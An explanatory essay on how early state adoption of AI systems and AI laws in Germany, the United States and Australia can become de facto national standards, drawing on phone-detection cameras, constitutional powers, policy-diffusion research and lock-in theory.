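# How state-by-state adoption of AI sets national standards before national law

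## The claim, and how three federations divide power over AI

In a federal country, state governments write many of the laws and buy much of the technology that people meet in daily life. They have often acted on artificial intelligence (AI) before the national parliament. When enough states make the same choice, it can become a de facto national standard, meaning a rule, product or technical design that most of the country follows although no national law requires it. It is an open question in Germany, the United States and Australia whether such a standard also leaves national lawmakers with fewer options later.

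Australia's phone-detection cameras are a well-documented example. They photograph passing drivers, software picks out the pictures that seem to show phone use, and a person checks those before anyone is fined. The New South Wales Parliament passed the law permitting the cameras in May 2018, and the state switched them on in December 2019 after a three-month trial in Sydney. The trial detected 100,000 drivers using a phone illegally among 8.3 million vehicles, according to CarAdvice's *Mobile phone detection cameras set to roll out across Australia* (2019). Although no federal law required it, at least six of the country's eight states and self-governing territories were using or installing such cameras by early 2025, and five of the six had the same supplier, Acusensus.

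### The chain from one state to the nation

The claim that early states set the national standard has four links:

1. One state buys an AI system or passes an AI law.
2. Later states make the same choice because the first one did.
3. Departing from the common choice becomes costly.
4. The national law, when it comes, copies what already exists or tolerates it.

All four conditions have to hold. If the later states would have acted anyway, the first state merely acted sooner, and if departing from the standard remains easy, the national parliament can still choose freely.

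Political scientists call it policy diffusion when other governments' earlier choices influence a government's choice. The cameras offer some evidence of it. In 2021 the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra, drafted its own camera law. The ACT Government's *Road Transport (Safety and Traffic Management) Amendment Bill 2021 Explanatory Statement* (2021) cites results from New South Wales, where the share of drivers caught with a phone fell from 1.22% in the pilot to 0.34% when the state sent only warning letters and 0.24% once it issued fines. The territory also consulted officials in other jurisdictions about the legal framework. A year later it chose Acusensus after a procurement process. The ACT Government's announcement, *Get your hand off it* (2022), mentions the company's record in Queensland and New South Wales.

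That is good evidence that the territory knew what its neighbours had done and used it. It is weaker evidence that the neighbours prompted its decision, since a government that has already decided will still cite a neighbour's success. The states also had the same problem at the same time. Queensland had raised its fine for phone use from $400 to $1,000 in February 2020, saw too little improvement, and turned to cameras after its own trial. New South Wales had no results from full operation when it passed its law, but Western Australia, Queensland and Victoria were already expected to enact similar ones, according to Carsales' *Mobile-phone detecting speed cameras come online*.

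The third link concerns switching costs, which are what a government pays to replace a system or rule already in use, including data transfer, retraining and legal change. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep a choice in place even though the government would now prefer another. The camera market stayed open for states adopting their first system. Acusensus already had contracts in other states, but South Australia still shortlisted two suppliers after a tender and tried both, according to the South Australian Government's *Mobile Phone Detection Camera Trial*. It is less clear how easily a state can switch once it has a system running. In Queensland, the vendor owns and manages both the AI system and the devices, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). A state that rents in this way has no equipment to write off if it leaves,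 but it would immediately be without cameras.

The cameras are not evidence for or against the fourth link, because there is no national camera law yet. According to Austroads' *Implementing the National Driver Distraction Roadmap*, federal and state governments have instead dealt with driver distraction jointly, through a roadmap that became a commitment under the National Road Safety Strategy 2021–2030. Austroads is the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies.

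### Supplier, function and rule

"Standard" here can refer to the supplier (who provides the system), the function (what governments use it for) or the rule (the legal terms for its use). Any one of these can become fixed while the other two stay open, so the claim is easy to overstate without separating them. For each case, it helps to ask which of the three has become fixed.

| Jurisdiction | Start | Offences detected | Acusensus? |
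|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | December 2019 | Phone; seatbelt from July 2024 | Yes |
| Queensland | July 2021 | Phone and seatbelt | Yes |
| Australian Capital Territory | February 2023 | Phone; seatbelt from November 2025 | Yes |
| Victoria | July 2023 | Phone and seatbelt | No |
| South Australia | June 2024 | Phone | Yes |
| Western Australia | January 2025 | Phone, seatbelt, speed, unregistered vehicles | Yes |

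Most of these dates come from the supplier, Acusensus. Victoria's comes from CarExpert's *Which Australian states and territories use mobile phone cameras*, and the Canberra seatbelt date comes from *Mobile phone detection cameras*, a guide by the motoring organisation NRMA.

What the cameras do became the most uniform across jurisdictions. Victoria uses another company's equipment for much the same purpose as its neighbours use Acusensus's, and seatbelt detection has spread to jurisdictions that began with phones alone. Queensland checked seatbelts from 2021, three years before New South Wales, the pioneer. The choice of supplier became partly uniform. Drive's *New traffic camera technology starts enforcing in NSW this week* lists Tasmania, Victoria and the Northern Territory as the places Acusensus does not supply. The rules became the least uniform, since each jurisdiction passed its own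 law and sets its own penalties, though there is some pull towards uniformity here too. A study by the Centre for Automotive Safety Research at the University of Adelaide, funded by South Australia, advised the state to add more cameras and movable ones, partly to align with other jurisdictions.

Queensland's experience also shows that a system can be in use before the rules meant for it are in place. The state issued its AI governance policy in September 2024, more than three years after the cameras started. A year later the auditor found that the transport department had still not carried out a full ethical risk assessment of the system, which made 208.4 million assessments in 2024. The policy's guidance did not say whether departments should apply the state's risk assessment tool to systems already running. The auditor recommended that it should, and the responsible departments agreed,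 so the cameras' early start delayed a full assessment but did not permanently exempt them.

Cameras reached the roads through procurement, the buying of goods and services by a public body. A framework contract makes procurement faster because one public body negotiates the terms and others may then order under them without a new tender. Bavaria's police arranged such a contract for data-analysis software that other German forces could also use. A framework contract can spread a supplier across a country without any parliament voting on it. Whether it also spreads a function or a rule depends on the laws each buyer works under, which differ among the three federations.

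### Germany

Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, may legislate wherever the constitution, the *Basic Law*, does not give the power to the federation. The federation has exclusive power to legislate on subjects such as defence, citizenship, air transport and telecommunications. In policing, it has a criminal police office with powers against international terrorism, and it can legislate on cooperation between forces. The Länder keep control of schools and of general police law, which covers the prevention of danger. A police force that uses AI to prevent crimes therefore needs a legal basis in its Land's police act, while federal law governs criminal procedure, which covers the investigation of crimes already committed.

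Many subjects are concurrent, including criminal, labour and economic law. On these, a Land may legislate only as long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, can displace an early Land law by legislating. For some concurrent subjects, including economic law, the federation must also show that a national rule is necessary, either for equivalent living conditions across the country or for legal or economic unity. The case for a federal law on AI in business would therefore be stronger if the sixteen Länder had conflicting rules than if their rules matched.

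The Länder also have a say in federal law. Their governments sit in the Bundesrat, the second chamber, where each has three to six votes, depending on population, and must cast them as a block. Ministers who have already bought a system may vote on the federal law that would regulate it. This is probably the most direct way early purchases could shape national law in Germany.

The Länder have even more power in administration, because they carry out most federal laws as well as their own. Article 91c of the constitution also allows the federation and the Länder to plan and run information technology together and to agree on common technical standards (text from Legislationline, a legal database of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), so they can agree to make a shared system binding on themselves.

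The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in every member state and prevails over conflicting German law, federal or Land. It classifies many police and school uses of AI as high-risk, which imposes duties on providers and users, and it lets member states adopt stricter rules on some matters, such as remote biometric identification. EU procurement law requires open competition for larger contracts and normally limits framework contracts to four years, so each buyer regularly has a chance to change suppliers. Because binding EU law already covers AI products in Germany, the Länder's early choices mainly concern which systems officials use and under what police or school law.

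### United States

American states can make laws without a constitutional list of their powers. They and the federal government govern the same people at the same time, which the National Association of Attorneys General's guide *The Law of Preemption* (2020) calls dual sovereignty. When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer it.

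What happens to state AI laws depends mostly on how far Congress overrides them. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may not set weaker pollution standards but may set tougher ones, and have done so. A ceiling bars states from exceeding the federal rule. Congress can also add an end date, called a sunset clause, or state expressly that complying with the federal statute does not free a company from liability under state law. Duke University (2022) lists examples of both. A floor could leave strict early state laws almost untouched, while a ceiling could override them, so a few words in a later federal act can determine whether the same state laws become a national model or lose their force.

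A draft bill from June 2026 shows how such choices combine. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". As worded, this temporary ceiling would probably leave in place state rules about how police or schools use AI.

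California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. US laws mostly define these models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build them. A state's rule can become the national standard in this field even if no state buys AI. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, and once it has set up the procedures that one large state demands, it has little reason to run looser ones elsewhere.

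Until Congress acts, political pressure alone does not override a state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. Government purchases have some protection from federal law. In the Boston Harbor case of 1993, the Supreme Court held that federal labour law did not override the terms a public agency set for its own construction project, because the agency was acting as a buyer and not as a regulator. Public purchasing is also more scattered in the United States than in Germany or Australia, because thousands of American cities, counties and school districts sign their own contracts.

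### Australia

Before 1901 the Australian colonies had their own parliaments, police and education departments, according to the Rule of Law Institute's *The Division of Powers* (2016). The drafters of the federal constitution had to persuade the smaller colonies that the national government would not dominate them. They gave it only the powers that needed to be exercised nationally or uniformly and left main areas such as health and education to the states, according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *Federalism* (2023). Section 51 of the constitution lists most of the federal subjects. These include corporations and telecommunications, which would give the federal parliament a basis for regulating AI companies, but not road traffic, general policing or schools.

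Australia's constitution also lets existing rules stand. Under section 108, reproduced in *The States*, a colony's laws on subjects that passed to the federal parliament stayed in force until that parliament made its own provision. Under section 109, a federal law prevails over an inconsistent state law, which is invalid to the extent of the inconsistency (AustLII, *Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act*). It can be hard to tell whether two laws are inconsistent, and the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office mentions disputes over subjects from IVF to hot air balloon rides. The Office also notes that section 109 applies only to laws, which include Acts and regulations. A state's contract to buy cameras is not a law, so section 109 does not apply to it. A federal parliament that objected to the purchase would have to regulate the conduct or the company within its own powers, or attach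 conditions to its grants to the state, as section 96 allows (edition with notes by the Australian Government Solicitor).

In practice, Australian governments often agree on a common framework and leave each jurisdiction to carry it out. In June 2024 they released a national framework for the assurance of AI in government, which recommends that agencies review risks at each phase of a system's life. State requirements still differ. Queensland was the first to require its agencies to follow ISO 38507, an international standard on AI governance, but it lets them choose their own ethical framework, while some other jurisdictions prescribe the ethical principles. Australia can therefore have a national framework without a national statute, and that framework can have limited effect on what a given department does.

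### What different evidence can contribute

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain from state adoption to national standard. Theory explains why governments copy one another and when early choices persist, so researchers know what to look for. Statistical studies of many policies are better than a single case at distinguishing governments that influenced one another from governments that responded to the same problem. But these studies mostly count laws, so they would seldom include a purchase like Canberra's cameras. Comparing texts can reveal that one state copied another's law, although both may have used the same model bill from a third party.

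Some older technology laws have been in place long enough for the national response to be known. Case studies of purchases show ownership, contract length and the legal basis for use, which all affect switching costs. The record for frontier AI is short, and the main evidence is the state laws themselves and the reaction to them in Washington. Forecasts have to rely on the older cases because no federal frontier statute exists yet to compare with the state ones.

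## Theory: why governments copy each other and when early choices stick

As the phone-detection cameras showed, states that make the same choice may have influenced one another or merely had the same problem. The same company may also have approached several governments. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies in different states become more alike. Theories of diffusion help to tell the two apart because they make different predictions about who should follow whom and how quickly.

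### Four reasons to follow another government

In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker compared how early American states had adopted 88 programmes. He looked for groups of states that adopted policies in a similar order, then checked whether the states in each group were in the same region. For the next twenty years, researchers mostly treated a state's own politics and economy and the influence of its neighbours as separate explanations for when it adopted a policy. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, found neither explanation plausible alone and combined them. In their model, the chance that a state adopts a lottery in a given year depends on its own circumstances and on what nearby states have already done.

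A neighbouring state's example gives politicians information about a programme whose effects are hard to predict. They can also cite it to justify an unpopular policy, and if the policy is popular, voters who see it next door will ask for it at home. Berry and Berry also expected the example to matter less in states where nobody wants the policy, since information about it is of little use there.

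In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguished four reasons why one government copies another and tested them on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes.

**Learning** means that a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. A government can learn from any other that has tried the policy, near or far, and more governments should adopt it as experience with it grows. Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the law. When that share rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city would adopt the law rose by 49%.

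**Competition** concerns what a government may lose to its neighbours. A town hesitates to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town, and a small town beside a large city has more to lose than the city. The cities in the study held back until others within ten miles had acted. Competition can also speed adoption when governments gain from having the same arrangements, as with infrastructure.

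**Imitation** means copying a policy because of which government adopted it, regardless of the policy's effects. Shipan and Volden compare it to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Imitation would lead smaller governments to follow larger ones. A city whose nearest larger neighbour already had the law was three times as likely to adopt it in any given year.

**Coercion** comes from a higher level of government. The US federal government pushed states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. In the smoking study, a state law reduced the odds of a similar city law by 26%, and a clause preempting local laws reduced them by 94%. Gilardi lists only learning, competition and emulation (another word for imitation) as mechanisms on which scholars agree.

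The four effects overlap. When Shipan and Volden put them into one statistical model, the estimated effect of the larger neighbour fell from tripling the odds to raising them by roughly 60%, mainly because cities had been learning from many places, including the larger neighbour. Imitation faded fastest. Two years after the neighbour's law, its estimated effect was little more than half as strong, while the effects of learning and competition had shrunk by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more readily, worried less about losing business and imitated less.

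The measure of learning is the weak point, because it records how many people already live under a law, not whether officials looked at the results. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that antismoking laws worked and that cities rarely repealed them. That defence is much weaker for AI systems, because governments often have little evidence of their effects when they buy them.

The speed at which a policy spreads helps show why governments adopt similar policies, because learning from another state takes time while somebody measures the results. Canberra's use of the New South Wales camera results looks like learning. Other states were expected to follow before full results existed, which better fits imitation of the largest state or a shared problem. Competition is more likely over rules on AI developers. A state that hosts these companies may fear that they will leave, and may wait for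 other states with AI industries to act first.

### How one state's rule spreads through companies

A state's rule can also affect the rest of the country without any other government copying it. A company that wants to sell in a large market with strict rules changes its product to comply, then sells that version everywhere because making one version is cheaper than making two. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's car emission rules. A company that has paid to comply may also want other states to adopt the rule, so that its competitors have to pay too.

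Suppose it costs a company 10 to meet a strict rule in California alone, 12 to meet it nationwide, and 5 to maintain two versions of the product. Complying everywhere costs 12 and complying only in California costs 15, so the company follows the rule nationwide. If the rule instead adds a cost to every unit sold, nationwide compliance might cost 40, and the company would sell two versions.

The effect works only if the market is too big for companies to abandon. The rule must also concern something a company does once for all its customers, such as designing an engine or testing a model, and it must be stricter than the rules elsewhere without contradicting them. Laws on frontier AI meet these conditions fairly well, but rules on how officials use AI meet them poorly. A supplier can switch off one function for one police force, so if a German state bans its police from using facial recognition,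 the ban does not affect police in neighbouring states.

Cars are a mixed case, because federal law also gave California's rule a formal route to other states. Engel's *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* explains that under the Clean Air Act, California may set its own vehicle emission standards, and other states may adopt those or stay with the federal ones. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. A state that formally adopts California's standards can hold companies to them, whereas companies that only extend their compliance voluntarily can stop when California repeals its rule or when keeping two versions becomes cheap. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, favours the formal route for AI, in which large states pass matching laws that then serve as the national standard.

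### Increasing returns

A choice that spreads widely may still be easy to undo. The main theory of why it might stick comes from economics. A process has increasing returns if each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than the alternatives. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) uses the term "path dependence" only for such processes, not for the looser idea that history matters.

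The idea goes back to the economic historian Paul David. As Page (2006) summarizes in *Path Dependence*, David proposed in 1985 that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could change the course of history. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes how Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the type bars from jamming. The Remington factory produced about a thousand machines with his QWERTY layout. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, schools taught it, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

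Pierson illustrates the mathematics with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at almost any value, and the first few draws have the most influence on that value.

The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns, and each has a counterpart in the purchase of an AI system:

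- *Set-up costs.* A police force that has connected its databases to an analysis system would have to pay for the connections again.
- *Learning.* Staff get better at using the system, and the supplier improves it with their experience.
- *Coordination.* Each user gains when others use a compatible system, for example because forces can exchange data.
- *Expectations.* Buyers who expect one system to become the standard choose it for that reason, and so help to make it the standard.

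All four tie a state to a supplier more obviously than to a rule, but Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, extends them to laws and institutions. Organisations train staff, write forms and sign contracts around an existing law, and all of these lose value when the law changes.

Not every technology has increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources. Arthur notes that two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of wider use level off. AI assistants for office work may coexist in this way if switching between them requires little new training.

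### A worked example with two systems

The simplest version of Arthur's theory has two types of buyer and two technologies. In an example with states as the buyers, half prefer system A by 2 points and half prefer system B by 2 points. Each state that adopts a system makes it worth 1 point more to later states. The states choose one at a time in random order, and each takes the system with the higher score. Past choices affect the next state only through the lead, which is the number of states with A minus the number with B.

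If A leads by one, a state that prefers B still gets 1 point more from B and chooses it. If A leads by two, the systems are equal for that state, and it follows its own preference. Once A leads by three, A is better by 1 point even for states that prefer B, so every later state chooses A. The same happens with B if B leads by three. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, gives the general rule that the choice locks in when the lead exceeds the strength of the preference divided by the gain per adopter, which here is 2 divided by 1.

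Until then the lead moves up or down by one with equal chance, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Such a gambler takes an average of three times three tosses to get three ahead or three behind, so the choice locks in after nine adoptions on average. In a quarter of cases it takes only three, because the first three states share a preference. If tied states toss a coin instead of following their own preference, the average falls to a little over six.

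In this model, the first state to choose greatly influences the outcome but does not decide it. Before any state has chosen, each system has an even chance of winning. After one state chooses A, A wins in two cases out of three, and after two states choose it, in five out of six. The first two or three states therefore matter much more than the tenth, simply because they chose early.

Arthur assumed an unlimited number of buyers and noted that lock-in is not certain when the number is limited, so the size of the federation matters. If exactly half of the members prefer each system and every order of choosing is equally likely, one system gets a lead of three at some point in 23% of the possible orders with eight members, the number of Australian states and self-governing territories. The share rises to 66% with sixteen members, as in Germany, and to more than 99% with fifty, as in the United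 States. Most American states would choose late, when one system already has a large lead, although they differ more in size and needs than the model allows.

A small subsidy helps little once the choice has locked in. At a lead of three, a bonus of slightly more than 1 point would bring the states that prefer B back to it, but at a lead of ten the bonus would have to exceed 8 points. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, draws the same conclusion for taxes and subsidies, and adds that buyers who correctly anticipate later choices can make the lock-in worse.

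### When a better national rule stops paying

Buyers in Arthur's model keep what they have chosen, and no higher authority can order them to change, whereas a federal parliament can often order states to. Suppose parliament finds a better rule that is worth 100 points to the country, but each state that has already adopted another rule loses 20 points by switching. The country gains 20 points overall if four states have to switch, but nothing if five do.

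This limit depends on how many states have adopted any system, whether or not they chose the same one. In the example with systems A and B, in 56% of cases neither system leads by three after five adoptions. A national parliament can therefore run out of profitable options before a national standard exists.

However, the cost of 20 depends on when the state switches. A state that switches mid-contract may have to pay for the old and new systems at once. When the contract ends, the state has to run a tender anyway, so part of the expense would have arisen without the new rule. Suppose that only data transfer and retraining then remain, at a cost of 5.

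| States that have already adopted | Net gain if all switch at once (20 each) | Net gain if each switches when its contract ends (5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +20 | +80 |
| 5 | 0 | +75 |
| 8 | −60 | +60 |
| 16 | −220 | +20 |
| 50 | −900 | −150 |

With the lower cost, the rule stops being worthwhile at the twentieth adopter instead of the fifth. Waiting for contracts to end also reduces the benefit. If the 100 points arrive evenly over ten years and the average state has two years left on its contract, the country loses about 20 points, which would cancel the whole gain in the case with sixteen states. A parliament can reduce the loss by announcing the rule early, limiting the length of contracts, or requiring suppliers to hand over data in a form that others can read.

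The end of a contract mainly reopens the choice of supplier. North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, has changed the supplier of its police data analysis software. A police force that changes supplier may well keep using such software for the same purpose and under the same statute.

A national parliament can also avoid the switching costs by exempting states that have already acted, but an exemption encourages others to act before the deadline. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which preempted local smoking laws but gave localities three months to pass their own. Localities adopted 89 new rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

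### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the best-known case against theories of this kind in 1995. Pierson sets out their argument in two parts. If nobody could have known at the time that another option was better, they see no point in calling the outcome inefficient, because everyone did the best they could. If somebody could have known, they expect markets to prevent the mistake. Patents and property rights allow an investor who sees that B will be better in the long run to finance it through its weak early years and profit later.

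This objection is serious in the worked example. When A leads by three, the supplier of B can win back the states that prefer B with a discount worth slightly more than 1 point, and a company with money and confidence in its product would offer it. Critics also dispute the historical examples, as Pierson acknowledges. Arthur repeats a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard is 35% faster than QWERTY, but critics doubt that better products really lost in such cases.

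Pierson accepts much of this for companies choosing products, but argues that it does not carry over to institutions, since nobody can patent a good law or raise venture capital for one. He also argues that politics corrects mistakes less well than markets do. A poorly performing public body seldom has a competitor that could take its customers, and it is hard to tell which part of a complicated policy has failed. Lawmakers also often make laws hard to change on purpose, because their opponents may govern next.

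Politicians also look less far ahead. Pierson cites David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security because that was "some other guy's problem". In the example, a minister with the same attitude who faces an election in two years counts only 20 of the 100 points. For that minister, the better rule is no longer worth adopting once one state has adopted something else.

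Pierson concedes that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new standard at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. He considers this a modest case, because switching was cheap and the difficulty was getting people to do it together. A national AI law could do the same where states would all be content with another standard but none wants to move alone. Where switching would be expensive for each state, Pierson doubts that governments will often be willing or able to force the change.

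The objection is stronger against the claim that early states saddle a country with inferior technology than against the claim that they leave national lawmakers with fewer options. States may have chosen sensibly given what they knew, in which case Liebowitz and Margolis would find nothing inefficient in the result, but a parliament that now prefers something else still has to pay to switch. The choice of supplier is probably the easiest to reopen, because suppliers can offer discounts to win the next contract, and nothing similar makes it easier to change a law.

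### Who asks for a national law

A parliament responds to pressure as well as to costs and benefits, and it may not act at all unless somebody presses it to. In 1985, E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian offered an influential explanation of why American environmental law had become federal. Environmentalists were still poorly organised when the first federal air pollution laws passed, but carmakers and coal producers were well organised and preferred one federal law to the prospect of many strict and conflicting state laws.

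DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007) developed this idea for climate policy. It argues that when states regulate, groups on both sides start to ask for federal rules at the same time. Environmentalists and the active states want a national standard so that other states share the cost, while companies want federal law to displace the state rules, a strategy known as defensive preemption. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, gives a similar history in *Environmental Protection*. It maintains that the science of global warming had long justified a federal response, and that the missing element was a credible threat that industry would be worse off without one.

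If this theory is right, state laws make a national law more likely, but they don't make it likely that the national law will copy them. Early state laws lead advocates to ask Congress for a minimum standard that states can exceed, and companies to ask for a limit that states can't exceed. The result depends on which side is stronger at the time. The fourth link of the claim, that national law copies or tolerates what already exists, therefore depends on more than the number of state laws.

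Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, explains federal environmental law through the interests of states. He argues that old industrial states were already moving towards regulating air pollution, and that federal minimum standards gave them a competitive advantage by imposing similar limits on less developed and cleaner states. He also argues that there is no federal climate law because most states would have lost from one in the short and medium term. His theory predicts a national law when enough states gain from extending the early rules, however many companies complain about a patchwork of state laws. For frontier AI, this would shift attention from developers to states without AI companies, whose representatives may see little reason to vote either way on a rule that costs their own industries nothing.

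State laws can also reduce pressure for a national law. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) examines whether local laws might build momentum for a state law (a snowball effect) or satisfy the people who wanted one (a pressure valve effect). The answer depended on the state. Antismoking policies moved up from cities in states with professional legislatures and strong networks of health advocates, according to *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, a research summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. If the same holds nationally, state AI laws are more likely to lead to a national law where the national legislature has expert staff and organised groups keep asking for one.

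## Statistical studies of which state policies spread and become national

Shipan and Volden studied only antismoking laws, which may be unusual. Studies that pool many policies can show how often state policies become national, and whether anything about the first states to adopt them helps predict which ones do.

### How often state policies become national

In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) compiled 170 policies that began in the states, some of them in the early nineteenth century. Of these, 81 (48%) later became national, meaning that Congress legislated, a federal court decided the matter or the president issued an executive order. They left out policies on which the federal government acted first, as well as alcohol prohibition, which many states reversed while it was spreading.

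They then tested whether anyone could have told the two groups apart in advance. They described each policy by 40 yes-or-no traits, such as its subject, the era when it began and the region of the first state. Other traits were whether that state was among the five richest or most liberal, and whether a known pioneer such as California or New York was among the first five adopters. They fitted a model to three quarters of the policies, used it to predict which group each remaining policy belonged to, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits.

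Predictions based on the 40 traits were right 57.3% of the time on average. Guessing that no policy would ever become national is right 52.3% of the time, so using the traits produced about eight more correct predictions out of 170. A more flexible method that can pick up combinations of traits did no better. Earlier research had linked several of these traits to success, and Connor and Clauset suspect that this research focused too much on policies that succeeded. California started some policies that became national, but about as many that spread only partway.

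Much of the small improvement over guessing may come from health policy. Nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national, all through HIPAA in 1996 or the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Whether a state health policy became national therefore depended heavily on whether Congress was passing a large health bill at the time.

Connor and Clauset also counted how many states had a policy when the federal government acted. The numbers were spread almost evenly from 1 to 50, with no tipping point after which a national law became likely. The average of 24.8 is therefore weak support for the rule of thumb that Washington acts once about half the states have. Predicting the number from the 40 traits was less accurate than guessing 25 every time.

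The 48% figure probably overstates a new state law's chances of becoming national, since researchers seldom record policies that never leave their first state. It also counts national rules that differ from the state ones, because the data record only whether the federal government acted on a subject, not whether it followed the states' terms.

### Forecasting the year of national action

Connor and Clauset had more success with timing. Policies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few states remain, and a logistic curve describes this pattern:

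P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ / (1 + P₀(eʳᵗ − 1))

Here P(t) is the share of states with the policy after t years, P₀ is the share at the start (usually one state in fifty, or 0.02) and r is the growth rate. If r is 0.5, the policy reaches 13 states after 5.7 years, 25 states after 7.8 and 37 states after 9.9. The forecast for national action therefore differs by only about four years depending on whether Washington acts at 13 states or at 37. If the policy spreads half as fast, the difference is about eight years.

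To forecast a policy, they randomly sampled the dates when the first states adopted it, shifted each date slightly, and fitted the curve. They then picked a state count at random from the historical record and noted the year the curve reached it. Repeating this 1,000 times gave a probability for each year. They tested the method on same-sex marriage, which Massachusetts introduced in 2004 and the Supreme Court made national in 2015, and on laws restricting the sale of medicines used to make methamphetamine, which began in Oklahoma in 1996 and became federal law in 2006.

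| Policy | States used | Probability on the correct year | Within two years of it | Ten or more years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | First 5 | 8% | 38.7% | 18.4% |
| Same-sex marriage | First 10 | 10% | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Methamphetamine | First 5 | 7.6% | 38.8% | 17.7% |
| Methamphetamine | First 10 | 7.0% | 26.3% | 32.2% |

The forecasts centred on roughly the right years but had wide ranges, and more data did not always improve them. Fifteen states passed methamphetamine laws in 2005, and the dates of the first ten adoptions gave no sign of this. The method was also tested on only two policies, both of which became national. It gives a year for any policy, including the roughly half that never become national.

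Connor and Clauset also forecast when there would be national action on two policies. The median year was 2023 for both legal recreational marijuana, which nine states had by July 2018, and "stand your ground" laws, which let people use force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. There was no national law on either by the end of 2023. This is only weak evidence against the method, because even if both medians were correct, two independent events would both come later a quarter of the time.

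### Party has overtaken geography

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. They asked which earlier adopters best predict whether a state will adopt a policy: nearby states, states with a similar population and economy, states that vote similarly, or states governed by the same party.

Their measure compares the actual pattern of adoption with chance. Suppose 16 states have a policy and a 17th is considering it. If 5 of the 16 are among the 15 states closest to it, which is about what chance would produce, the measure is close to 0. If 10 of them are, which would happen by chance about once in 500, it is close to 1. A statistical model then estimates how much a higher value raises the chance that the state adopts the policy.

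Until 2000, geography was the best predictor of which states would adopt a policy. It mattered as much in the 2010s, with a coefficient of 0.42, but party control mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers. DellaVigna and Kim simulated a policy that starts in California. It spread mostly through the West under the patterns of the 1990s, but under those of the 2010s it went to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

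Policies also spread faster than they used to. The share that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years grew, but the share that reached more than 20 did not. If AI laws follow this pattern, a state's law could quickly become common among states run by the same party and then stall well before it spreads nationwide. It could still affect the remaining states through companies that apply one set of procedures everywhere.

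### Which states pass AI laws

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. They modelled each state's first AI law much as Berry and Berry had modelled lotteries.

Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65% lower odds of adopting an AI law. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid the subject when voters fear for their jobs. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer laws, but the study used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so it can't explain why one state acted and another did not. Its effect is also hard to separate from the pandemic's over so few years. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic control were somewhat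 more likely to adopt AI laws, though the evidence for both was weaker.

Neither neighbouring states nor states with similar politics had a statistically significant effect on adoption, but there were too few laws to rule one out. The estimate for neighbouring states is compatible with anything from cutting the odds of adoption by more than half to raising them almost fifteenfold.

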